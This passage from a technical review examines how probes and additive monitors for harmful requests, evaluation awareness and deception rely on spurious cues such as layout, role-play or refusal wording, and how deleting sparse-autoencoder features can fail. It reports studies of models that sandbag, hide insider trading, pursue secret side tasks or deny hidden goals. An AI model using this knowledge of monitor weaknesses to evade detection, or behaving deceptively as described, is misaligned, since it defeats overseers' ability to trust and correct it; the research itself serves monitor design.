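A readout would probably have exposed some of this. The naive Bayes classifier is also an additive model, and its terms are certain to be labeled correctly, unlike internal features. As an invented example, suppose "kill" makes up 1 in 1,000 words of the harmful prompts and 1 in 20,000 words of the harmless ones. Each occurrence then adds log(20), or about 3, to the score. Anyone who sorted the terms by size would see this and could predict the false alarm about Python. Training such a classifier takes seconds, so a team could do it before training a probe. Like a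 count of active features, it would show only which cues are in the data.

### Test awareness

Some researchers train probes to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would make safety evaluations misleading, and such a probe could warn evaluators. The probes are usually trained on benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary use. Benchmark questions also look different from chat messages, since many have lettered answer options or a fixed layout.

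*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used four groups of prompts to separate a prompt's layout from its purpose. The first group contained benchmark questions from three standard collections of knowledge, science and mathematics problems. The second contained chat messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. The third contained ShareGPT messages that a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The fourth contained the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified the prompts in each group as tests.

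| Prompts | Layout | Purpose | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Free-form | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Benchmark | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| ShareGPT messages | Free-form | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, and its results follow the layout column exactly. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova selected ShareGPT messages that matched the benchmark questions in length. Formal tone does not explain it either, because rewriting the messages in academic prose with the same layout still led the probe to classify only about 0% of them as tests.

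The same study's remedy was a paired probe trained on all four groups, so that layout no longer predicted the label. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests.

It is less clear what the paired probe detects. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four groups, and in both layouts every example of ordinary use came from ShareGPT. A probe that recognised the topics people bring to a chatbot would get the same results. The MuTual group is also a weak example of a test, because the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although these are benchmarks too. Pairing removed one spurious cue, but the source of the prompts remained a confounder.

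Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, trained probes on other prompts and tested them on Devbunova's groups. For ten Gemma models, the AUC at the best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75. This range is biased upward because they chose the best layer using the test results. The average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. They also tested probes on a different set of questions, where the AUC stayed above 0.98 after rewrites that disrupted the model's own answers. But most of these rewrites only add a fixed instruction before or after the question, so any cue in the question's wording would remain.

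The same study includes a small readout attempt, which its researchers call exploratory. They compared the direction of a probe on Gemma-3-1B with that of each SAE feature, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. No feature scored above 0.20. The square of the cosine gives the share of the probe that one feature can account for, at most 4% here, so reproducing the probe would take at least 25 unrelated features of this strength. A reviewer would therefore not have found a single "test" or "layout" feature that explained the probe.

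The features whose activity differed most between tests and ordinary use were more revealing, and most of them responded to formatting. Feature 547, for example, tracks layout. Its average activity was only 1.0 to 2.7 on the groups with a benchmark layout, but 13.8 to 46.6 on the free-form groups. It looked like a modest sign of a test only because the MuTual lines raised its average on tests to 23.1, compared with 15.9 on ordinary prompts. A reviewer could have discovered the layout cue from this feature, but only by using Devbunova's four groups to break down the average.

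### Deception

Deception is harder to label than harmful requests or test prompts, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false and means it seriously. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, avoided the need for labelled lies with a clever piece of training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

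1. Take a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present it as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Collect the activations for the answer but drop the last five tokens, so that the answer breaks off before it becomes true or false.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction the model had received.

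The words of the answer are the same in both cases, so the probe cannot rely on them. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probes had AUCs above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms.

However, the two instructions differ, and the probe may be detecting a trace of the instruction to pretend. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the facts only 2.5%. The researchers conclude that these probes capture the intent to deceive. But the result would look much the same if the probes captured other things that the instructions evoke, such as role-play or fiction. Their probe trained with the original instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

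In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether the company knew about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. On a set of similar situations, where a role pressures the model to deny known facts, this probe had an AUC of 0.374. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697, but the researchers picked those instructions after seeing which did best on that set.

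Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the original probes more systematically, both on Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on the paired instructions and the other on role-playing scenarios with an incentive to lie. The researchers wrote situations in which the model says something false without trying to mislead anyone, so any alarm is a false positive.

- For sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and the recital of a line from a play, the false-alarm rates of both probes were between 87% and 100%.
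- For translating or paraphrasing a lie that someone else had told, they were below 36%. The same was true of answers in the role of an alien visitor.
- For answers in the role of a medieval peasant, the rates were 96% for the role-playing probe and 4% for the paired-instruction probe.

The recital is the best-controlled of these tests. The researchers took lies from the original data, such as a student's excuse that "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", and told the model that it was an actor rehearsing the line. The probes still flagged the same words, even though they were no longer deceptive. The tests with invented answers are less well controlled. The paired-instruction probe was trained on unfinished statements, but Gupta and colleagues tested it on complete answers, which could have caused some of its false alarms. Their published example of an alien's answer is also true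 (it names Russia as the largest country), so the low rate on that test may partly reflect a lack of false answers.

The results for the peasant show that the two probes use different cues. If the paired-instruction probe responded to any false statement, it should have flagged the peasant's superstitions. A cue such as "the model has been told to say something untrue" would fit its results better, but nobody has tested that.

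### A probe whose score points the wrong way

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects several kinds of lies by language models. One set consists of questions about whether the model knows how to carry out a hazardous task. An answer counts as a lie if the model denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained five types of probe on other lies, at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1, and tested them on this set. All ten AUCs were between 0.12 and 0.19.

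An AUC of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen honest answer scores higher than a randomly chosen lie 85% of the time. These probes must therefore detect some difference between lies and honest answers in this set, but score it with the wrong sign.

An invented example shows how a simple cue could do this. Suppose the probe gives a lower score to any answer that reads like a refusal. This might work on the training data if most of the lies in it are confident inventions. Suppose also that 80% of the lies in the hazardous-task set read like refusals ("I don't know how to do that"), compared with 10% of the honest answers. A lie then scores higher than an honest answer only if the honest answer reads like a refusal and the lie does not, which happens in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of pairs. The scores tie when both answers or neither read like refusals, which happens in 26% of pairs. Ties count as half, so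 the AUC is 0.02 + 0.13 = 0.15.

Moustafa and colleagues instead propose that the model represents a false denial under safety pressure in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. A surface cue would produce the same numbers. Comparing true and false denials with identical wording could distinguish the two explanations.

Reversing the probe's sign would raise its AUC on this set to about 0.85 but make it fail elsewhere. In a game where the model must pretend to be something it is not, the logistic probe scored 0.76 at the shallower depth and 0.84 at the deeper one, with the correct sign. On a third set, of multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, it scored 0.64 and 0.31 at the same two depths. Averaging a reversed result with a correct one can give an unremarkable 0.5, so a team should report the AUC for each kind of test data separately.

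Adding products of pairs of activations and using SAE features both made little difference. The products allow a probe to express interactions, but adding them lowered the score in the game to 0.66 and 0.67. On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, adding them raised the score on the hazardous-task set from 0.35 to 0.54, which is still close to guessing. SAE features did no better than raw activations. With logistic regression on Gemma, both scored 0.67 in the game and 0.48 on the multiple-choice questions, and the features scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the other two sets.

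The researchers could at least inspect the features in the SAE probes, but the study doesn't report which ones had the largest coefficients. A large negative coefficient on a refusal feature would have been a clear warning.

### An attempt to read a deception probe

The closest work to such a readout is *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), which uses principal components instead of SAE features. Yoo and Skapars ran Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and computed the first 100 components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini then described the component and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception in other settings.

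A probe trained on these scenarios relied most on five components, four of which received low ratings (3 or 4 out of 10). Two of the four distinguished denial from admission, but mainly through explicit words like "No" and common phrases of denial. The other two captured how assertively the model wrote. Reading the descriptions therefore revealed plausible surface cues in a deception probe without a controlled test set.

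Yoo and Skapars then retrained the probe on only the 19 components that had twice received a 6, the highest rating given. The table gives the AUC on two new kinds of deception. The last column is a rough ceiling, from a search that chose components using labelled examples of the new data.

| Test | All activations | 19 selected components | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying in a report about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
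| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

A third test was not very informative, because the original probe already scored 0.874. As a control, the researchers instead kept the 19 components with the greatest variance, which did clearly worse on both tests in the table. The results are more encouraging than those of the pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues, where deleting features that looked irrelevant helped on two tasks and hurt on the third. They are still preliminary, because they come from one model, one layer and a training set with only 59 honest answers, and because the descriptions are as open to error as the names of SAE features. For instance, one of the top-rated components also relied on explicit "Yes" and "No" answers.

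### Better results in late 2026

More varied training data can make deception probes much more reliable. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 163,016 conversations, drawn from 28 sources, that the research organisation FAR.AI built to train lie detectors. A conversation counts as a lie if the model's last answer contradicts something it has reason to believe, usually a fact established earlier in the text.

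The researchers designed the collection to make several shortcuts useless. Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. The collection includes honest and dishonest first answers, each followed by honest and dishonest replies, so a probe cannot infer the reply's label from a dishonest first answer. Lies and honest answers are equally common, and the researchers controlled for length and number of messages. In the sources where a model wrote its own lies, they added text from elsewhere so that a probe could not just learn to recognise the model's writing.

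They also adjusted the scoring. When the probe monitors a conversation, they score it once with the reply "Yes" inserted and once with "No", and use the difference. If a villainous role or an alarming topic adds the same amount to both scores, that amount cancels out.

The main tests used language model agents with software tools. Some of the agents had instructions to pursue a secret side task. The best probes had an AUC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best monitors that read the agents' actions, but not their private reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. Performance was still rising when the researchers had used all their training data.

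Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probe on models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked two of these models about the same goal, which only one of them had. Both denials had the same form, so a reader could not tell from the text which was a lie, but the probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. This test does not control for other differences between the two models. When the researchers compared true and false denials by a single model, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. They suspect that this last model does not fully believe it has the goal. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the probe's AUC on this model rose to 0.93.

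The probe might flag a false denial only because the question touches on a subject from the model's special training. One model allows a partial check because it promotes a particular company only to customers on a paid tier. The probe caught 94% of this model's false denials on that tier. When the prompt said the customer was on the free tier, where the model behaves normally, the probe flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. A question about a subject from the special training is therefore not enough to trigger the probe.

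These results show that probes need not fail as earlier ones did. But checking how readily each model would admit to a lie worked about as well as the probe on the eight models, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The best probes are also the hardest to read. One is a small transformer, the same kind of network as a language model, that combines activations from many tokens and six layers. An average of simple linear probes came within 0.05 of it on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 the linear version scored 0.89 and the transformer 0.98. Sarcasm and recital would also be good tests for these probes, since a sarcastic remark or an actor's line can be false without being a lie.

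### What controlled tests and readouts can each find

Each controlled test covers only a cue that someone has thought of, as with the edited chest scans. It would have been hard to predict that a medieval peasant would set off one deception probe and not the other. A readout can suggest cues to test, as the descriptions of principal components did for explicit denials.

A readout can easily miss phrasing, however, because its effect can be spread across many features. Suppose a typical way of wording harmful requests adds 3 to a monitor's score, which multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 20. If 100 features share this effect equally, each adds 0.03 and changes the odds by 3%. A reviewer would dismiss each feature's curve as unimportant, but rewording the prompt would change the score by the full 3.

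Controlled test sets can have flaws of their own. The language model that Devbunova used to rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions sometimes filled in the answers. This initially went unnoticed and hid much of the standard probe's reliance on format. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests with the answers present and 94% to 95% without them.

An additive monitor would allow a team to combine the two methods. If x is the list of feature values for the original prompt and x′ the list for its rewrite, the change in the sum is

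Σ [f_j(x′_j) − f_j(x_j)],

plus the changes in any pair terms. The test therefore gives the total effect of the rewrite, and the model divides it exactly among the features. In the invented example above, the team could rewrite several hundred prompts and average each feature's change. A consistent shift of 0.03 would then stand out from the noise, although nobody would notice it on a plot. The team would end up with a list of the features that carry the phrasing, whatever their names.

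The same list could reveal a flawed test. If a rewrite is supposed to change only the phrasing, but much of the difference comes from features for length or for a filled-in answer, the team needs to fix the rewrites before concluding that the monitor is at fault.

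## Removing a flagged feature when correlated features carry the same cue

Finding a cue in a readout is most useful if the cue can then be removed. The obvious way to remove it is to delete the feature that carries it, but the cases so far leave it unclear whether this works. The Anthropic team zeroed the academic-formatting feature but did not report whether formatting still lowered the score afterwards, and pruning features by relevance gave mixed results on three of the 113 datasets. Later experiments measured the effect of deletion more directly. Deletion worked very well in one and poorly in two others, probably because other features often carry the same cue.

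### A profession classifier that relied on gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues reported the successful experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

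Their repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Train SAEs on every layer of the language model, and estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were zero. In this case, 67 features had a large enough effect to keep.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features and at the words it makes more likely, and mark the features that have nothing to do with the task. The researchers marked 55 of the 67, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
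3. Set the marked features to zero inside the language model.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

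The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no examples of male nurses or female professors. For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and deleted those instead. The resulting classifier had the same overall accuracy on profession, 88.5%, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%. A person's judgment was therefore at least as good a guide to which features to delete as labelled examples of the cue.

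Retraining could have undone the repair, because gender still helped predict the training labels. It didn't, probably because the researchers had deleted features throughout the language model. Features in later layers that depended on the deleted ones would have lost that input. Deleting a curve from an additive monitor is a weaker intervention, because it removes one term from the final sum and leaves every other feature unchanged.

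The test was also easier than most audits. Gender is a familiar concept, and the researchers knew it was the cue because they had built the dataset around it.

### The same idea as a benchmark

Other researchers later turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs. In place of a person, a probe trained to predict gender ranks the features, and the benchmark deletes those at the top. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

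score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training data − original accuracy)

By this formula, the original experiment scored 26.6/31.1, or 0.86, before retraining and 1.00 after. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) got far lower scores on the benchmark when they deleted the top 20 features, again using Pythia-70M. They compared one large SAE with two ways of combining eight smaller ones. In "bagging", the eight SAEs train on the same activations but start from different random weights. In "boosting", each SAE learns to reconstruct whatever the earlier ones missed.

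| Professions | One large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect or journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon or psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney or teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

The best method closed only 1% to 7% of the gap. Several differences from the 2024 experiment could explain this. The benchmark deleted 20 features instead of 55, took them from a single layer, and selected them by a probe's ranking instead of a person's judgment.

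Bagging scored low. Its eight SAEs learn from the same activations and find many of the same features, so the combined list contains near-copies. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that there may be more than 20 similar gender features, so deleting 20 would leave the rest in place. Boosting produces fewer copies and scored higher on all four pairs, although its lead over the single large SAE is within the margin of error on most of them.

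### Deletion with and without a penalty

*Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner test of deletion by itself, using a method for detecting toxic messages to chatbots. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the activations of Mistral-7B. Their sparse autoencoder had 65,536 features, and they used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each feature was relevant to the task, based on its ten strongest examples. A feature for requests to find someone's home address was judged relevant, while features for the word "According" and for repairing things with Crazy Glue were judged irrelevant.

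The researchers subtracted every irrelevant feature from the activations before training the classifier. They also added a penalty to the training objective:

prediction error + β · Σ |θ · w_c|

Here θ is the classifier's list of weights, w_c is the direction of irrelevant feature c in the activations, and β sets the penalty's strength. The product θ · w_c is large when the classifier's weights point along that direction. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most positive cases and most of its alarms are correct.

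| Task | Ordinary training | Features deleted | Deleted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 41.0 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Which answer people prefer | 69.0 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Diagnosis from a conversation | 63.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

Deletion alone made no clear difference on any task. Wu and colleagues explain this with the example of a hiring model. An employer can delete the applicant's gender, but the name Alice still reveals it. Unlike deletion, the penalty also discourages the classifier from using unflagged features whose directions are similar to a flagged one. It might not catch a proxy with a very different direction, and the name could be such a proxy.

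Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with spurious cues, because penalties on a classifier's weights often help it generalise. The best generic method that Wu and colleagues tried reached 44.8 on toxic messages, 5.6 points below their own method. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen features would show how much the choice of features matters, but their ablation study did not include this control. They also did not rewrite messages to test whether any particular cue had lost its effect.

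*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) takes a similar approach without naming any features. It searches for directions shared by examples that belong to different classes but get the same prediction, then retrains the classifier's last layer so that these directions alone no longer lead to the right label. This could catch cues that no single feature represents, but with no names to check, a reviewer could not easily tell whether the method had removed something useful.

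### Why deleting one copy is not enough

In the formatting example from the first section, the additive monitor had a constant of −2, a "harmful topic" feature that adds 3, and a formatting feature that adds −2.5. Suppose that two features, A and B, respond to formatting instead of one, and are always active together. The data determine only the sum of their effects, −2.5, so many pairs of values fit equally well. The table shows the score of a harmful, formatted prompt before and after someone deletes A.

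| Effect of A | Effect of B | Original score | A deleted | A deleted, model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25 | −1.25 | 18% | 44% | 18% |
| −2.5 | 0 | 18% | 73% | 18% |
| 0 | −2.5 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| −4 | +1.5 | 18% | 92% | 18% |

In the top row, deletion halves the effect of formatting, and the prompt still falls short of the 50% threshold. Refitting the model then restores the full effect, because B takes on the whole −2.5. If A and B are near-copies that occasionally disagree, refitting restores almost all of it. In the bottom row, deletion overshoots, so formatting now raises the score and a harmless formatted prompt goes from 1% to 38%.

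The training method influences which row a reviewer sees. An L2 penalty favours the even split, because 1.25² + 1.25² is half of 2.5². An L1 penalty is the same for the top three rows, so with near-copies it tends to keep whichever feature is slightly more predictive. Explainable boosting machines tend towards an even split because their training cycles through the features in small steps. An even split makes a shared cue harder to notice, because with ten copies each curve would contribute only −0.25.

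Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define it as follows. Suppose that some function of feature i is approximately a sum of functions of the other features:

h_i(x_i) ≈ Σ h_j(x_j), summed over all j other than i

Suppose a function h_i of feature i nearly equals the sum of functions h_j of the other features. Then for any number Δ, we can add Δ · h_i to the curve of feature i and subtract Δ · h_j from each of the other curves, and the model's predictions barely change. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different curves. Most software centres every curve at zero, but this fixes only the simplest case, where a constant moves from one curve to another.

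This can happen even when the features do not look alike. In a simulated example from Zhang and colleagues with seven features, the outcome depends directly on features 1, 5 and 6, and feature 5 is roughly the square of feature 3. A model with features 1, 5 and 6 had a typical error of 0.528, and replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised the error to 0.539. Since random noise alone accounts for about 0.5, a reviewer would have little reason to prefer the correct model.

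Training can discourage a model from spreading a cue across correlated features. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for the average correlation between the contributions of each pair of features. In one test with two identical features, the ordinary model used both, while the penalised model used one or the other, depending on its random starting point. When the features were only 90% correlated, the penalised model more often used the one that determined the outcome.

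Concentrating a cue in one curve makes its effect easier to see in an audit. But the remaining copy may be the one with the more innocent name, and if someone deletes it and refits the model, the new model will use the other copy. The penalty also requires a model that can be trained by gradient descent, such as an additive model made of small neural networks, so it does not apply directly to explainable boosting machines. Zhang and colleagues add that it targets only linear correlation. In their tests, the penalised curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly.

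### How an SAE splits or hides a concept

An SAE can produce overlapping features even without bagging. Earlier work cited by Gadgil and colleagues suggests that small SAEs tend to learn broad features and large ones specific features, so a concept that has one feature in a small SAE may be split among several in a large one. Formatting, for example, might become separate features for headings, numbered lists, citations, tables and mathematical notation. A prompt in the style of a journal article would activate all five. If each contributes −0.5, deleting only the citation feature raises the score of a harmful prompt from 18% to 27%.

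The penalty on active features causes another problem, known as feature absorption. Suppose one direction in the activations represents formatting in general and another, at right angles to it, represents mathematical notation. Text with mathematical notation always has both. The SAE could represent it with two features, each with an activity of 1, for a total penalty of 2. It could also learn a single feature that points halfway between the two directions. This feature reproduces the same activations with an activity of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Training therefore favours a mathematics feature that absorbs the general formatting signal, and the general feature stays at zero on mathematical text.

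A reviewer who deletes the general formatting feature would then leave the cue in place for every prompt with mathematical notation. Tian and colleagues observed that some well-named features miss texts they should respond to, and absorption could also explain some of these cases.

We can use correlated activity to find a split concept, because its parts are often active together, but not to find absorption, where the two features are rarely active on the same text. Comparing the features' directions is more useful for finding absorption. In this example, the general feature and the mathematics feature have a cosine similarity of 0.71, far above what we would expect from unrelated features.

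Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, make this kind of comparison by matching each feature in one set to the closest direction in another and averaging the similarities. In late layers of a Llama and a Qwen model, features that predict harmful answers pointed in similar directions to features that identify the prompt's language, but in a Gemma model the two sets remained largely separate. Deleting safety features inside a language model could also change the language in which it answered, so a deletion can remove more than the intended cue as well as leave some of the cue behind.

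Even a thorough list of features to delete may no longer apply after the SAE is updated. Gadgil and colleagues trained each SAE five times and compared every feature with its closest match in each of the other four runs. For the large SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity of these matches was only 0.27. A team that replaces its SAE should therefore repeat the audit.

Because of these problems, it is better to delete features in groups. The rewriting test from the previous section can help identify which features belong in a group. After deleting a group, the team should repeat the test, both before and after any refitting. If refitting brings the cue back, the team should change the data so that formatted and unformatted prompts are equally likely to be harmful within each topic. Formatting then no longer helps the model predict harm, whichever feature carries it. Devbunova's paired probe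 took this approach and was far less sensitive to layout than the standard probe.

### Different algorithms, different curves

If many sets of curves fit the data equally well, the choice of algorithm may determine which cues a reviewer can find. Chang, Tan and colleagues compared additive models on ten datasets in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020). The four best algorithms had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves sometimes contradicted each other.

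Chang and colleagues' clearest example uses records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict who will reoffend. An explainable boosting machine that cycled through the features had an AUC of 0.743, and its curves showed an effect of race. A greedy version, which always improved the most useful feature next, had an AUC of 0.745 and showed little or no effect of race. Someone reading only the greedy model could conclude that race played no part. They think stronger features correlated with race had taken over its effect.

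They also removed race from the rotating model and refitted it. The prediction error rose by only 0.10% overall, but by 6% for the 31 Asian defendants, a group too small to support firm conclusions. The overall change could be small because the remaining five features stand in for race, or because race contributed little to begin with. Comparing each racial group's average score before and after the removal would better test whether the bias was gone.

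These results suggest using the rotating version for an audit, because a cue that appears faintly in several curves is still visible. In current versions of InterpretML, this requires turning off the greedy steps.

The choice of algorithm also affects the shape of the curves. Chang and colleagues took real patient records, replaced the outcomes with ones generated from known curves, and checked how well each algorithm recovered those curves. Algorithms did best when the true curves resembled the kind they produce, whether smooth or jagged. The explainable boosting machine learned a jump at a systolic blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve had none. Chang and colleagues attribute a dip near 225 in the real data to doctors treating patients more aggressively above that value, but their simulation shows that the algorithm can produce a jump there without any such cause.

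### Looking at all the good models

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best current compromise is to show experts a range of good models instead of one. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to do this. They divide each feature into intervals, so that a list of numbers ω, one for each interval, describes the whole model. A model counts as good if its loss, which combines prediction error with penalties for complexity, is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible, typically 1%. Checking every model is impossible, so they approximate the good ones with an ellipsoid:

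(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω_c is the model at the centre, and the matrix Q determines how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction. Correlated features make the ellipsoid long and thin, because raising one feature's curve and lowering another's barely reduces accuracy.

The researchers used this to check a sudden drop in the curve for the P/F ratio, the measure of lung function with many missing values. They sampled 10,000 good models. The drop appeared in 7,012 of them, but in some of the others the curve jumped upward at the same point. The interval contains only about 0.012% of the patients, or roughly three people, so the curve's height there hardly affects accuracy. With so few patients, the interval can't include the value that stood in for the 60% of patients without a measurement, so the result casts no doubt on the explanation of the notch at that value. But a reviewer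 could easily waste time on a dramatic drop or jump that is based on only three patients.

The ellipsoid also gives the lowest and highest importance that a feature can have in any good model. In data on diabetes, blood glucose was important in every good model. An auditor could calculate the same range for a suspected cue, and a minimum near zero would mean that some good model barely uses it. But if two features are copies of the same cue, each has a minimum of zero even if every good model needs one or the other. The auditor would have to minimise the importance of both features together.

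If a user's edit would make the model too inaccurate, Zhong and colleagues' software finds the closest model that is accurate enough. When they tried to remove a jump in the blood-pressure curve of the diabetes model, the software returned a curve with a smaller jump. This protects against careless edits but is the wrong safeguard when removing a spurious cue, because the software measures accuracy on data that contain the cue. It may therefore leave part of the cue's effect in place or shift part of it to other features.

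### Chance findings among thousands of features

Some features have no real connection to the label. If a researcher tested each of the 131,072 features in the RAGLens SAE at the 0.1% level, about 131 would appear significant even if none were related to hallucination. Each of these has a name, and a reader can usually invent a reason why it might matter.

Ranking the features doesn't avoid the problem. The version of RAGLens trained on AggreFact used 1,236 summaries to select its top 1,000 features. Even if every feature were binary and unrelated to the label, the top 1,000 would each appear to carry at least 0.004 bits of information about it. A strong cue would still stand out, since the invented-dates example two sections earlier carried 0.091 bits. But many of the weaker features could have been selected by chance, and deleting those would only simplify the model.

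Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs:

1. Create a fake version of every feature, called its knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other as the real features do, but the procedure that generates them never uses the labels.
2. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the real features and the knockoffs together.
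3. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's coefficient from the size of the real one's. Call the difference W.
4. Select the features for which W is at least some threshold t. Choose the smallest t that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the share of false discoveries that one is willing to accept.

The knockoff method works because an unrelated feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score far below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many unrelated features score far above theirs.

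Enkhbayar applied this to classifying 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using features of Pythia-70M. The test covered the 512 features with the highest average activity, out of 32,768. With q set to 10%, the method selected 129 of them, so on average no more than about 13 should be false discoveries. That guarantee is approximate here because the knockoffs were generated as if the features followed a bell curve, whereas most SAE features are zero most of the time.

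The paper goes further and describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold for lack of data. The paper also treats strongly negative values as a sign of misleading features, although its method assumes that unrelated features will produce such values by chance.

Near-copies cause a more serious problem because the method tests whether a feature adds information about the label beyond what the other features provide. If two features are exact copies, neither adds anything to the other, so both count as unrelated to the label even if they carry the strongest cue in the data. Close copies also weaken the test for all the other features. In the version that Enkhbayar used, if the features have equal variance and even one pair has a correlation of 0.99, every feature's knockoff must have a correlation of at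 least about 0.98 with the original. Real features then have little chance of scoring higher than their knockoffs. Grouping similar features before the test would reduce this problem.

Enkhbayar notes that the method detects association, not necessarily a causal role for the feature. Academic formatting did predict harmlessness in the bioweapons data, so a feature for it could pass the test as a true discovery. Knockoffs can therefore shorten the list of curves a reviewer has to read, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the remaining features should affect the score.

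## When features interact: what single-feature curves hide

In the previous section, readouts misled because several features carried the same signal. A curve can also mislead when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A plain additive model cannot represent this, because a given value of a feature always adds the same amount to the sum.

### Role-play and false statements

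A hypothetical deception monitor has two on-or-off features. One is active when the language model says something false, and the other when it is playing a role. All four combinations are equally common. A false statement outside role-play is deceptive 90% of the time. In the other three combinations the rate is 10%, because true statements and false statements made in role-play rarely deceive anyone.

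The best additive fit on the probability scale starts from the overall average, 30%. False statements average 50% and true statements average 10%, so their effects are +20 and −20 points. Ordinary conversation and role-play also average 50% and 10%, so they have the same effects. Adding these effects to the overall average gives the fourth column of the table. The last column shows the best fit on the log-odds scale, which monitors normally use.

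| Statement | Setting | Actual rate | Additive, probability | Additive, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Ordinary | 90% | 70% | 81% |
| False | Role-play | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| True | Ordinary | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| True | Role-play | 10% | −10% | 1% |

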